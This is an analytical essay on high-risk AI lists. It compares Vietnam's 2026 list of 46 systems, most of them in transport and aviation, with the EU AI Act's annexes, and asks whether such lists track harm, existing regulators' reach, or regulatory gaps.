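# High-Risk AI Lists: Do They Follow Harm or the Reach of Existing Regulators?

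## What a high-risk list does, and the question about it

Some general artificial intelligence laws now in force apply their strictest duties only to uses on an official high-risk list. Vietnam issued such a list on 30 June 2026. It has 46 entries, each naming one system or use. According to *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (Viet Nam News, 2026), 31 of them are in transport, including systems that control vehicles without human oversight and systems that direct traffic signals. The other 15 cover education, healthcare, banking, the courts, and ethnic and religious affairs.

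There are two possible explanations for so many transport entries. One is that cars and trains kill people when their controls fail, so anyone trying to prevent the worst harm would list many of them. The other is that transport already has a ministry with engineers, licences and long practice in certifying machines, which can draw up thirty-one things to certify far more readily than anyone can for an all-purpose chatbot. If the first explanation is right, the strictest duties protect people from the greatest dangers, but if the second is right, they protect people mainly where inspectors were already at work.

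### How a risk-tiered law works

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring of citizens. Companies may sell software for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruiters or helping decide who gets a loan, if they meet a long set of requirements. The third level carries only a duty of transparency, so a company that runs a chatbot has to let people know that they are talking to a machine. The Act doesn't regulate other uses, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives spam filters and video games as typical examples.

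Vietnam's law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, has a similar structure. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it first prohibits certain acts, such as exploiting children or the elderly, or using simulated people to deceive the public in ways that cause serious harm. It then sorts systems into three tiers. The middle tier covers systems that can mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, and the low tier covers all remaining systems.

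In both places, the requirements for testing, documentation and routine inspections all fall under the high-risk tier. Transparency duties often require only a notice or a label, and a ban leaves regulators nothing to supervise except breaches. The choice of which systems count as high-risk therefore decides most of what each law does in practice.

### What changes once a system is listed

Suppose a company sells software that marks pupils' essays and ranks the pupils, a use on Vietnam's list. The company is the *provider* because it puts the system on the market under its own name, and the school that uses it is the *deployer*.

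If the software were low-risk, the provider would classify it, put it into use, and have to explain itself to the authorities only if there were signs of a violation or of an effect on someone's rights. Because the software is listed as high-risk, the provider must instead compile a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. It must also run a risk management system, keep technical files and logs, and build the software so that a person can oversee it and intervene. The implementing decree also requires suitable and representative training and test data, according to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* in the newspaper Lao Động. Inspectors may check the provider periodically, whereas they would normally check a low-risk provider only after an incident or a complaint.

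The essay-marking software must also pass a conformity assessment before it can lawfully go into service, and again after any significant change. In this assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that some entries on the list require an outside certifier, while others let the provider assess itself. A foreign provider needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, and also a commercial presence or authorised representative there if its entry requires certification.

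Listing also changes who pays for accidents. If a high-risk system injures someone even though everybody followed the rules, the deployer has to compensate the victim and may then try to recover the money from the provider or the developer. The deployer is exempt only if the victim caused the harm entirely and on purpose, or if the harm came from an event such as a natural disaster or emergency.

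The European duties are similar, but in 2026 legislators postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Lists, criteria and thresholds

Drafters can define "high-risk" in several ways, and Vietnam has tried two of them on the same subject. Article 9 of its law uses *open criteria*. A system is high-risk if it can cause significant harm to life, health, lawful rights or the national interest. That judgment depends on the system's effect on rights and safety, its sector, and how many people it reaches. Anyone could apply these criteria to a new product, even one that no official had thought of.

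The decree that followed in May 2026 replaced this with a *closed list*. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* reproduces the rule, under which a system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list and otherwise medium-risk or low-risk. Tilleke & Gibbins read the rule the same way. Harm is still the reason for having a list, but it no longer decides whether a particular system is high-risk.

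A decent argument for closing the list is that a provider can look up whether its product is high-risk, whereas open criteria leave it to judge its own product, with an obvious motive to be lenient. But a closed list covers only what its last revision included. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Martin Ebers has made this complaint about the European categories, which he considers predefined and inflexible.

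The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the classification rules, exempts a listed use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the software performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider may argue that a listed system is exempt, but adding an unlisted one requires an amendment.

Most lists classify a system by its *intended purpose*, the use its provider says it is meant for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, ties this to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, a jeweller who weighs gold on a kitchen scale sold for baking is using it outside its intended purpose.

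That works badly for an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, which its maker sells for nearly any use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material suggested otherwise. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as a presumption that providers may find hard to overcome. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

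A *capability or compute trigger* avoids the question of purpose because it applies to the model underneath the product. A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks, such as drafting a complaint to a landlord, translating a menu and writing code, and companies can build it into many products. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A leading laboratory's newest flagship is a frontier model now, but it will stop being one when ordinary phones can run something as good. The AI Act does not use this term, but it uses "high-impact capabilities" to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

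Capability is hard to measure, so legislators often use computation instead. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps), that triggers legal requirements. The European threshold for the heavier duties on general-purpose models is 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone knows how people will use a model. But it is an indirect measure of harm, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger.

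### Three accounts of what gets listed

A *sectoral regulator* is a ministry or agency that already supervises one field, such as the agency that approves medicines before pharmacies may sell them. Its *regulatory reach* is the set of activities it has the legal powers and staff to supervise.

*Expected harm* is the number of exposures, times the chance of harm in each, times the severity of that harm:

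expected harm = exposures × probability × severity

Stairs injure far more people each year than parachutes do, because nearly everybody uses stairs. For the same reason, a dull piece of software can do more harm than a frightening one. Suppose a surgical robot performs 10,000 operations a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing the patient, so one death is expected. Suppose also that a hiring filter reads 5 million applications and wrongly rejects one in a hundred, or 50,000. The robot does more harm only if a death counts for more than 50,000 lost chances at a job. Many people would say it does, but they would have to state that judgment explicitly, and no list includes a figure for it.

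The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves out the number of exposures. But when the Commission amends the list, it has to consider how widely people use a system and how many people it could affect.

According to the *harm-tracking* account, a list covers the uses with the greatest expected harm. If this is right, the list should include uses wherever the product of the three numbers is large, even in fields that no agency supervises, and omit trivial uses even in heavily supervised fields.

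According to the *reach-tracking* account, a list covers the fields that have a regulator. If so, entries should cluster under ministries, the busiest ministries should have the most entries, and harms that fall between ministries should be absent. Some entries should also be there mainly because an agency already had a procedure for them.

On the *gap-filling* account, a list covers *residual harm*, the expected harm that remains after existing law has taken effect. An airliner's autopilot could kill hundreds, but certification has already removed most of that danger, so the residual harm is small. On this account, a list should have few entries for aviation and medicines and many where the law is weak. For a well-regulated field like transport, that is close to the opposite of the reach-tracking prediction.

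| Kind of use | Harm-tracking | Reach-tracking | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great harm; a regulator exists, but its rules miss the AI | listed | listed | listed |
| Great harm; a regulator already controls it well | listed | listed | left off |
| Great harm; no regulator | listed | left off | listed |
| Little harm; a regulator exists | left off | listed | left off |

Only the last three rows separate the accounts. A driverless bus could fit either of the first two rows, so Vietnam's 31 transport entries alone don't show which account is right. Supervised fields are often dangerous ones because governments set up many of their regulators after disasters. A list that followed regulators without considering harm would therefore still cover a good deal of it.

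The official criteria do not settle the question. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must consider several factors before adding a use to the list. Some concern harm, including how much has already occurred, how far it could extend and whether it can be reversed. Others concern gaps in existing Union law, such as how far it already prevents the risk or offers redress. A new entry must also fall within an area already on the list, however large the harm. These rules govern additions, not the original risk levels. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes those levels as the result of an abstract, top-down assessment by the legislator, so the content of the lists is better evidence of what they follow than the stated reasons for them.

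There is some reason to suspect that the reach of existing regulators matters. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared American federal documents on AI with experts' judgements of which sectors are most vulnerable. Gaps in coverage tended to fall where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. That fits the idea that coverage follows regulators' reach, but the study also suggests that officials may have been filling gaps, and so held back where older safety standards already applied.

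### What a use escapes by staying off the list

CV-sorting software is high-risk in the European Union. Hiring is not among the six fields on Vietnam's list, so a provider there would probably only have to give the authorities an explanation on request, however many applicants the software wrongly rejected. The Union encourages providers of unlisted systems to follow voluntary codes, and other law still applies to them, including the bans, data protection and ordinary claims for damages. They do not have to meet the high-risk requirements that apply before anyone is hurt, above all the conformity assessment.

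Legislators sometimes return to a harm they missed. Apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images belong to no industry and had spread widely by the time the European Union acted. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the risk as severe and an explicit prohibition as urgently needed. The ban required this new regulation, passed by the Parliament and the Council, and has applied since 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

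Listing too many systems also burdens companies. According to the same regulation, late standards and late national arrangements made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and a small company gains nothing by paying for an assessment of harmless software. But the provider of a harmless system on the list will complain, while nobody has the same reason to report a harmful system that is missing. In Vietnam, nobody could even ask for a frontier model to be listed on its own, because the decree's classification applies to AI systems and covers a model only as a component of a specific system.

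## Vietnam's list of 46 systems

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not list high-risk systems. Article 13 leaves the list to the Prime Minister, who also decides which systems on it need a certificate from an outside body before use. The rest of the law gives the list's drafters some guidance, most of it loose.

Article 9 sets the test of significant harm. Article 6 calls for stricter management of AI in "essential sectors", meaning those that directly affect life, health, rights or public order, and names healthcare and education. In healthcare the concerns are patient safety, reliability in real conditions and the protection of health data. In education they are whether a system suits the learners' age, how it assesses and sorts them, and their privacy. Article 6 also has ministries write detailed requirements, consistent with the law, for AI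 in the sectors they manage. Article 1 excludes AI used only for defence, security or cipher work. An October 2025 draft of the law, reproduced in VIBonline's *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO* (2025), still defined general-purpose models, but the final text does not.

Transport has 31 of the 46 entries, although Article 6 of the law doesn't mention it. Healthcare and education, which someone reading only the law would have expected to dominate the list, have five between them.

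### From draft to decision

The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list in early February 2026. MLex's *Vietnam releases draft list of high-risk AI systems under AI law* (2026) reported the release on 4 February, while Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Decision promulgating the List* (2026) dates the start of the consultation to 9 February. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the draft covered fields such as transport, energy, water, telecommunications, healthcare, education, finance, insurance, and administrative and legal affairs. It set out five groups of criteria for high-risk status and three for systems that would need outside certification, with thresholds for each. Certification was meant for AI used as a safety component in a high-risk product, which would probably include the automatic brake on a train.

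The draft was also organised differently from the final list. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, a report from the state news agency, describes four broad categories: systems that affect human rights, systems that affect public safety and security, systems in essential public-interest sectors, and systems whose consequences spread widely or are hard to remedy. Only one of the four is about sectors. The others concern what a system does to people, whichever ministry those people deal with. Software that rejects thousands of job applicants would have fit under one of these categories, though the draft may not have listed it.

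The government then decided the list's legal force before its contents. On 30 April it issued Decree 142, which made it a closed list. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) noted that officials were still preparing the entries at that point, and the law firm VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported that the government was still consulting on the list in mid-May. The decree took effect on 1 May and the list on 15 August, so for three and a half months Vietnam had a high-risk tier with no systems in it.

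The decree's criteria for high-risk status largely follow Article 9. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, they also include links to critical infrastructure, how much of its task a system automates, how much it contributes to the final decision, and whether people can intervene.

Officials worried about listing too many systems. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) says the decree may exempt internal tools, office software, technical editing, some back-end processing and creative work. LuatVietnam's *The Ministry of Science and Technology to define high-risk AI categories* reports a similar intention to leave out software that offers analysis or recommendations for reference only, and systems whose decisions a person can reject before they take effect.

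The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the final text, groups its entries by sector only. Energy, telecommunications and insurance no longer have headings. Water supply remains in two transport entries, and power supply in entries about airports and air traffic control. Most of what remains of the draft's "administrative affairs" is ethnic and religious affairs, the second-largest group in the final list. MLex's summary of the February draft doesn't mention that field, though the summary may have omitted it.

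### What the 46 entries cover

Each entry has a name, a description with conditions, and a mark for the type of conformity assessment. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) stresses that an AI system used in one of the six sectors is high-risk only if it also meets the conditions in the entry.

| Sector | Entries | Share of list | Apply only where no person checks | Need an outside certifier | Main public body in the field |
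|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 67.4% | 26 | 0 | Ministry of Construction |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 15.2% | 3 | 4 | Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs |
| Education | 3 | 6.5% | 0 | 0 | Ministry of Education and Training |
| Healthcare | 2 | 4.3% | 1 | 1 | Ministry of Health |
| Banking | 2 | 4.3% | 2 | 0 | State Bank of Vietnam |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 2.2% | 0 | 1 | Courts and public prosecutors |

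The Ministry of Construction handles transport because it absorbed the Ministry of Transport in a 2025 merger. The first transport entry is very broad. It covers AI that drives road vehicles, trains, river boats, ships or aircraft without continuous human supervision, and AI whose decisions directly determine a vehicle's movements in ways that may affect safety. Read literally, the second part could include the emergency braking in an ordinary car, if it uses AI.

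Another entry covers traffic lights and train dispatch. Two more cover tunnels, bridges, expressways and city utilities, one for AI that operates them and the other for AI that decides a structure is unsafe and closes it. A fifth covers systems that catch offenders or identify faces in real time at transport hubs. The sixth covers software that approves, rejects or suspends licences and other files within the Ministry of Construction's responsibilities, but the same software in an office that licenses pharmacies would not be on the list.

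The remaining 25 transport entries are all about aviation, which makes up 54% of the list. Separate entries cover systems that keep aircraft apart, clear them for take-off, choose their parking stands and decide how much fuel they get. Others cover systems that look for debris on the runway, screen baggage or deny passengers boarding. One covers software that searches satellite images for buildings that rise into flight paths, and another background checks for airport identity cards. Conventional autopilots and collision-avoidance systems are exempt if they received their type certificate before the current civil aviation law took effect.

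This makes the count of 31 a poor measure of how much the list covers. One entry covers every self-driving car, ship and train, while another covers only the assignment of aircraft stands and boarding gates. Some of the aviation entries also overlap. One on take-off slots and gates applies only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year, while the entry on stands and gates has no minimum. If the drafters had put aviation into a single entry, as they did with self-driving vehicles, the list would have 22 entries, with seven on transport, the same number as on ethnic and religious affairs.

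Ethnic policies are state programmes of support for ethnic minorities and the areas where many of them live. Separate entries cover software that scores applications for this support, software that makes the final decision, and software that stops payments on suspicion of fraud before anyone has verified the suspicion. Others cover the automatic distribution of budget money, the verification of information about ethnic or religious matters, and decisions on registrations. The last entry covers systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them.

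The fraud entry is under the ethnic affairs heading, but its description refers simply to people's entitlement to benefits. A pension office using such software could argue either way about whether the list covers the software.

Two of the ethnic affairs entries also seem to conflict with the law itself. They describe systems that accept or reject information or applications with no review by the competent authority. Under Article 27, AI does not replace the authority of public decision-makers, who are responsible for reviewing its results, and the decision repeats the principle that AI must not transfer officials' powers. A public agency probably could not lawfully run these systems in the form described. An agency that operates any high-risk system must also publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data.

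In education, the list covers three kinds of system. The first supplies self-study material for the curriculum on a large scale from "uncontrolled data sources". A homework tutor that draws on the open web and serves pupils across the country seems to fit. The second marks or ranks learners where the results count officially within the national education system. The third monitors learners through biometric data such as face recognition or eye tracking, or causes them distress or invades their privacy by sending frequent automatic alerts about their attention or expressions.

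The list is closed, but the provider of a homework tutor must still judge what "large scale" means. Under the third entry, a provider may have to know before launch whether its alerts will distress children. The Ministry of Science and Technology will guide providers who cannot determine their system's risk level, so officials may make some of these judgments case by case.

Healthcare has two entries, both for machines that act on patients or guide operations. One covers surgical robots, and the other covers robotic equipment that carries out a treatment on a doctor's order without a health professional confirming each adjustment. Neither would cover a program that reads X-rays or decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first.

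The banking entries cover high-value electronic transactions and lending decisions, and both depend on sums that the State Bank of Vietnam sets. If the State Bank sets a high loan threshold, software that refuses thousands of small loans will stay off the list. The judicial entry covers only large-scale biometric identification at the place where the unlawful act or damage occurred, for use in civil cases in the public interest. It might cover, for example, identifying people from cameras around an illegal waste dump. The list has no entry for software that predicts judgments or recommends sentences.

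### The condition that nobody checks

Of the 46 entries, 32 apply only if the system acts without a person's approval, confirmation or supervision. The entry on tall buildings near airports is borderline because it applies where nobody has inspected the site. Some of the other 14, such as the entry on automatic final decisions on ethnic policy benefits, imply this condition without stating it separately.

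For example, a bank's software that scores borrowers and decides on large loans is on the list if the bank lends on the software's decision alone, but not if a loan officer independently approves each loan, even if the model and the borrowers are identical. Two aviation entries also expressly exclude systems that only give recommendations.

There are reasonable arguments for this condition. A competent person who can stop a bad decision makes harm less likely, and the condition keeps much ordinary advisory software out of a costly procedure. It also gives providers a reason to keep people involved, which is one of the law's goals.

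But a provider can take its product off the list by adding a human approval step, and the entries do not define how careful the approval must be. A loan officer who spends twenty minutes on each file and one who clears four hundred files in a morning may both count, although the second is unlikely to catch many errors and the software is in effect making the decisions.

The criteria for listing a system also differ from the requirements the law then places on it. A listed system must allow people to supervise it and intervene, but nobody has to approve every output. An automatic air traffic control system can remain automatic if its provider builds in a way for a human controller to take over.

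### Which systems need an outside certifier

Only six of the 46 entries require a certificate from an outside body. Four are in ethnic and religious affairs: final decisions on ethnic policy benefits, suspension of benefits, automatic budget allocation, and classification by ethnicity or religion. The other two are a treatment robot that works without confirmation of each adjustment and a biometric system for civil cases.

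Providers of the other 40 may assess themselves or hire an assessor. These include every transport entry, so the maker of a driverless train may confirm its own conformity with the AI law. In February the ministry had proposed certification for safety components, a category that fits trains and aircraft much better than systems used in a benefits office. The final list mostly reserves certification for decisions about people's rights.

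One possible reason is that transport equipment already faces other checks. Viet An Law says companies that build AI into products must meet the specialised product laws as well as the AI rules. An outside AI certificate for an autopilot might therefore add little to aviation certification, whereas software that stops benefit payments faces no comparable inspection. The decision gives no reasons, though, and this explanation doesn't account for everything. Read literally, the healthcare entries could let a fully autonomous surgical robot go through self-assessment while requiring a certificate for one that follows a doctor's order.

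VCI Legal reported in May 2026 that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out certification. Providers must also publish the results of their assessments on a government portal and repeat the assessment after an incident.

### Who chose the entries

The Minister of Science and Technology formally proposed the decision, and Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed it on the Prime Minister's behalf. No other minister appears in the preamble. The entries name two bodies, the State Bank and the Ministry of Construction, but that doesn't show that either body wrote the entries that mention it. The specialist vocabulary in the aviation entries doesn't show who wrote them either.

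It is therefore unclear who proposed the 25 aviation entries or who removed energy, telecommunications and insurance. The science ministry's submission report to the Prime Minister and the other ministries' comments on the drafts could settle this, but neither has been found. Energy, for example, might have been dropped because its regulator objected, because the drafters thought existing law was sufficient, or because nobody supplied usable wording by June. The second reason would support the gap-filling account, while the first and third would suggest that existing regulators influenced the list.

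Official statements do little to explain transport's share of the list. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) describes the list as a basis for supervising systems with significant effects on rights, public interests and security. That description would equally fit a list with 31 healthcare entries. China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* attributes transport's share to the government's focus on public safety and critical infrastructure. This is plausible, but it is a commentator's interpretation, and a focus on critical infrastructure would not explain why the energy and telecommunications headings disappeared.

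### Deadlines

The list has been in force since 15 August 2026, but nobody has yet had to comply in full. The Prime Minister of Vietnam gave providers and deployers of systems already in operation on that date until 1 September 2027 to comply in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other sectors.

Systems that start operating within six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. As a result, a hospital that began using a surgical robot in July 2026 has six months longer to comply than one that began in October. For a time, listed systems may also go into service before their conformity assessment, although the law normally requires it first. Authorities can still suspend a system during the transition if it poses a risk of serious damage.

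According to Viet An Law, the decree required providers with systems in use before March 2026 to send a notice and a transition plan through the government's AI portal by the end of June. The Prime Minister's decision containing the final list came out only on 30 June. In early June, the portal was not yet open, and Tilleke & Gibbins knew of no formal alternative for submitting notices. *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, announced that the portal began operating on 28 August, almost two months after the deadline.

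### The State Bank's own three levels

Ten days before the list took effect, the newspaper Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026) reported that the State Bank had proposed a separate classification for AI in banking, with three levels of risk. The proposal's stated aim is to tighten control over how banks use AI.

Article 6 allows a sectoral regulator to write this kind of rule. The national list may reflect only a small part of a regulator's interest in AI. It has two entries for banking, but the State Bank wants to classify the industry's AI systems more generally. The State Bank already has examiners and reporting channels for banks, and it can act on its own classification without asking the Prime Minister for an amendment.

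The two schemes can classify the same system differently, because Article 6 does not require the State Bank's levels to match the Prime Minister's list. If the State Bank adopts the proposal, a bank's lending software could be at the State Bank's highest level but not on the national list, because a loan officer approves each loan.

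## The European Union's two lists

The EU AI Act has two high-risk lists, while Vietnam has one. Annex I names existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and aircraft, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by one of those laws. Annex III names uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or assessing asylum claims. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, Annex I deals with products already under safety law, while Annex III deals with stand-alone systems that mainly threaten people's rights.

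A list that takes its entries from older laws will almost inevitably follow the reach of the regulators who enforce them. Annex III is a better test of what legislators think deserves the strictest duties, because its drafters had no such laws to copy and had to choose the entries themselves.

### Annex I: products that already had a safety law

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that one of the Annex I laws covers, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

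Software that reads chest X-rays informs a diagnosis, so the EU's medical device rules put it in a class that normally needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The software therefore meets both conditions and is high-risk, although Vietnam's list omits it. A meditation app that its maker sells for general wellbeing is not a medical device, so Annex I doesn't cover it, even if many people with depression rely on it.

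Applying this test does not require an estimate of the harm the AI might do. The drafters relied on judgments that earlier legislators had made about lifts, toys and pacemakers, often long before anyone put machine learning in them. Those judgments took account of harm, since legislators usually require an outside assessment for products that can injure or kill, but they mostly concerned physical danger and exist only where there was already a product law. Annex I therefore follows the reach of existing regulators by design, though it carries over an older estimate of danger.

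### Why a lift and a car get different treatment

When the Act became law, Annex I listed 20 product laws, 12 in Section A and eight in Section B. AI is high-risk under both sections, but the Act's high-risk duties apply only under Section A.

Section A covers products such as toys, lifts, pleasure boats, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices. The laws on these products set broad safety requirements, and manufacturers have to show that their products meet them. A notified body checks the riskier products. If a lift maker adds an AI safety component, the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, logs and human oversight apply directly to that component, and the notified body checks them when it assesses the lift.

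Section B covers cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ship equipment, aircraft and aviation security. In most of these fields a public authority approves the design. The EU's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft, for example, and national authorities approve car models. An AI emergency brake in a car can be high-risk, but the car maker has no duties under the high-risk chapter. According to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, only the classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions and the Act's closing articles apply to Section B products. Most of those articles require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes rules for the sector.

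Under the same regulation, the sector's own laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course", with no date set for cars or aircraft. Until the Commission acts, the older vehicle safety rules still apply, but they may not cover matters such as the quality of training data.

Vietnam's approach is very different. More than half of its entries concern aviation, and the provider of an AI system that detects runway debris has to comply with the AI law itself. A European provider of the same system would look to the aviation rules. Having an aviation regulator may have led Vietnam to write entries for the field, but it led the EU to keep the AI Act's duties out of it. An existing regulator can therefore be a reason to put a field on a high-risk list or to keep the list's duties from applying to it, and the number of entries in a field doesn't show which has happened.

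### Annex III: eight areas of use

Annex III has 25 entries in eight areas. The table below also gives the main bodies that supervised each area before the Act. Details vary between member states.

| Area | Entries | Examples | Existing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions | Data protection authorities, for the use of personal data |
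| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks | National energy, water, transport and network-security regulators |
| Education | 4 | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating in exams | National ministries and inspectorates, no EU regulator |
| Employment | 2 | Sorting CVs, allocating work, deciding on promotion or dismissal | Labour inspectorates, equality bodies and courts |
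| Essential services | 4 | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage | Financial supervisors for lenders and insurers, courts and ombudsmen for benefits |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Assessing evidence, predicting reoffending, lie detectors | Courts, police complaints bodies and data protection authorities |
| Migration and borders | 4 | Assessing travellers, examining asylum and visa applications | Courts and data protection authorities |
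| Justice and democracy | 2 | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote | The courts themselves, and electoral authorities |

Some public body already had a role in every area of the annex, so a definition of regulatory reach that counts any such role covers the whole annex and is too loose to be useful. A labour inspector could investigate an employer who discriminated, but no agency had to approve CV-sorting software before employers used it. Data protection authorities could act against unlawful use of personal data, but they didn't routinely test whether a face recognition system was accurate.

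By a rough count, only three of the 25 entries in Annex III, those on infrastructure, credit scoring and insurance, covered areas where a regulator already routinely examined how firms ran such systems. Another 11 concern police, border agencies, courts and elections, where the state is usually the deployer and no ministry was prepared to certify its tools. The drafters would probably not have put so many entries there if they had simply followed the regulators with the most engineers and inspectors, so Annex III looks much more like an attempt to fill gaps in regulation.

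Annex III also covers emergency triage, help for judges in applying the law, and hiring in all but a few minor roles, none of which is on Vietnam's list. But the wording of an entry can exclude uses similar to the ones it covers. One entry covers decisions on whether people are eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare. In the European Commission's official examples, a system that invites people to a mammogram and evaluates whether they are eligible is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the entry, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities among them. Yet a woman may miss her screening if the second system overlooks her, as she may if the first rejects her.

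### How the drafters chose the eight areas

The Commission first proposed a test for high-risk AI in its February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence. An application would be high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector and from its particular use. The examples of risky sectors were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment software would normally not count as high-risk, since a scheduling fault seldom endangers anyone.

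Three of those four examples are fields with strong regulators, so a law on this pattern would probably have looked more like Vietnam's list. But the White Paper made exceptions for recruitment and remote biometric identification, which would count as high-risk in any sector. Supermarkets, hospitals and shipping lines all hire people, so a list of sectors alone would have to leave out most hiring or include nearly the whole economy.

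The Commission dropped the sector condition when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In the impact assessment, it considered separate rules for each sector but preferred a single law for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes for all other AI. The White Paper's healthcare and transport examples went largely into Annex I. Energy became part of the infrastructure area, and the two exceptions became areas of their own.

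For the stand-alone uses, the Commission's staff reviewed a large pool of known AI applications. For the uses they selected, they set out the possible harms, the criteria that weighed most and the supporting evidence. Much of that evidence was published studies and reported cases, such as research on bias in face recognition. The staff estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would fall under the requirements, but they did not estimate how many people each use would harm. Harm was the stated reason for choosing a use, but nobody ranked uses by expected harm. Uses that researchers or journalists had already investigated were also more likely to be selected.

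The proposal had 21 entries. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, agreed on their position in December 2022, and the Parliament endorsed its own in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council deleted three entries: police detection of deepfakes, software that searches large data sets for patterns of crime, and checks on whether travel documents are authentic. It added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure.

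All three deletions eased the burden on police and border agencies, whose own governments were doing the negotiating. At least two have an innocent explanation, because a tool that spots a faked video or a forged passport may well protect people more than it threatens them. But expected harm alone probably doesn't account for the deletion of crime analytics, since software that searches data on thousands of people can direct suspicion at the wrong ones.

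The Parliament wanted a longer list. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a comparison of drafts, shows that the Parliament's version of the opening recital added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the things the law should protect. Its additions to Annex III included systems meant to influence elections and software that monitors students for cheating, and both survived the negotiations. The negotiators dropped another addition, the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, although these reach hundreds of millions of people. The EU's Digital Services Act already required those platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so a law that aims to fill gaps could reasonably leave these systems out.

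In March 2024 the Council of the EU (2024) circulated the agreed text and marked every change from the Commission's proposal. Education grew from two entries to four, while law enforcement shrank from seven to five. Negotiators partly moved one kind of police use into the Act's bans, which now prohibit using profiling alone to predict that a person will offend.

### What it takes to add a use

The Commission can amend Annex III by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The Parliament or the Council can block the measure within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission must also review the list every year.

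Under Article 7, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already in the annex. The second condition is hard to apply because the annex includes no measure of each entry's risk. The Commission might reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it compares a new use with the most dangerous entry or the mildest one.

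Article 7(2) lists 11 criteria for judging the risk. Several correspond to the parts of expected harm. Others concern the affected person's position, such as whether they can opt out, whether they depend on the result and whether the deployer has much more power than they do. The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits.

The last criterion, reproduced in *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, is how far existing Union law already prevents the risk or offers redress other than claims for damages. If a rejected job applicant could only sue for compensation, the criterion would still favour listing the hiring software. The case for listing would be weaker if Union law gave the applicant a quick way to have the decision reviewed.

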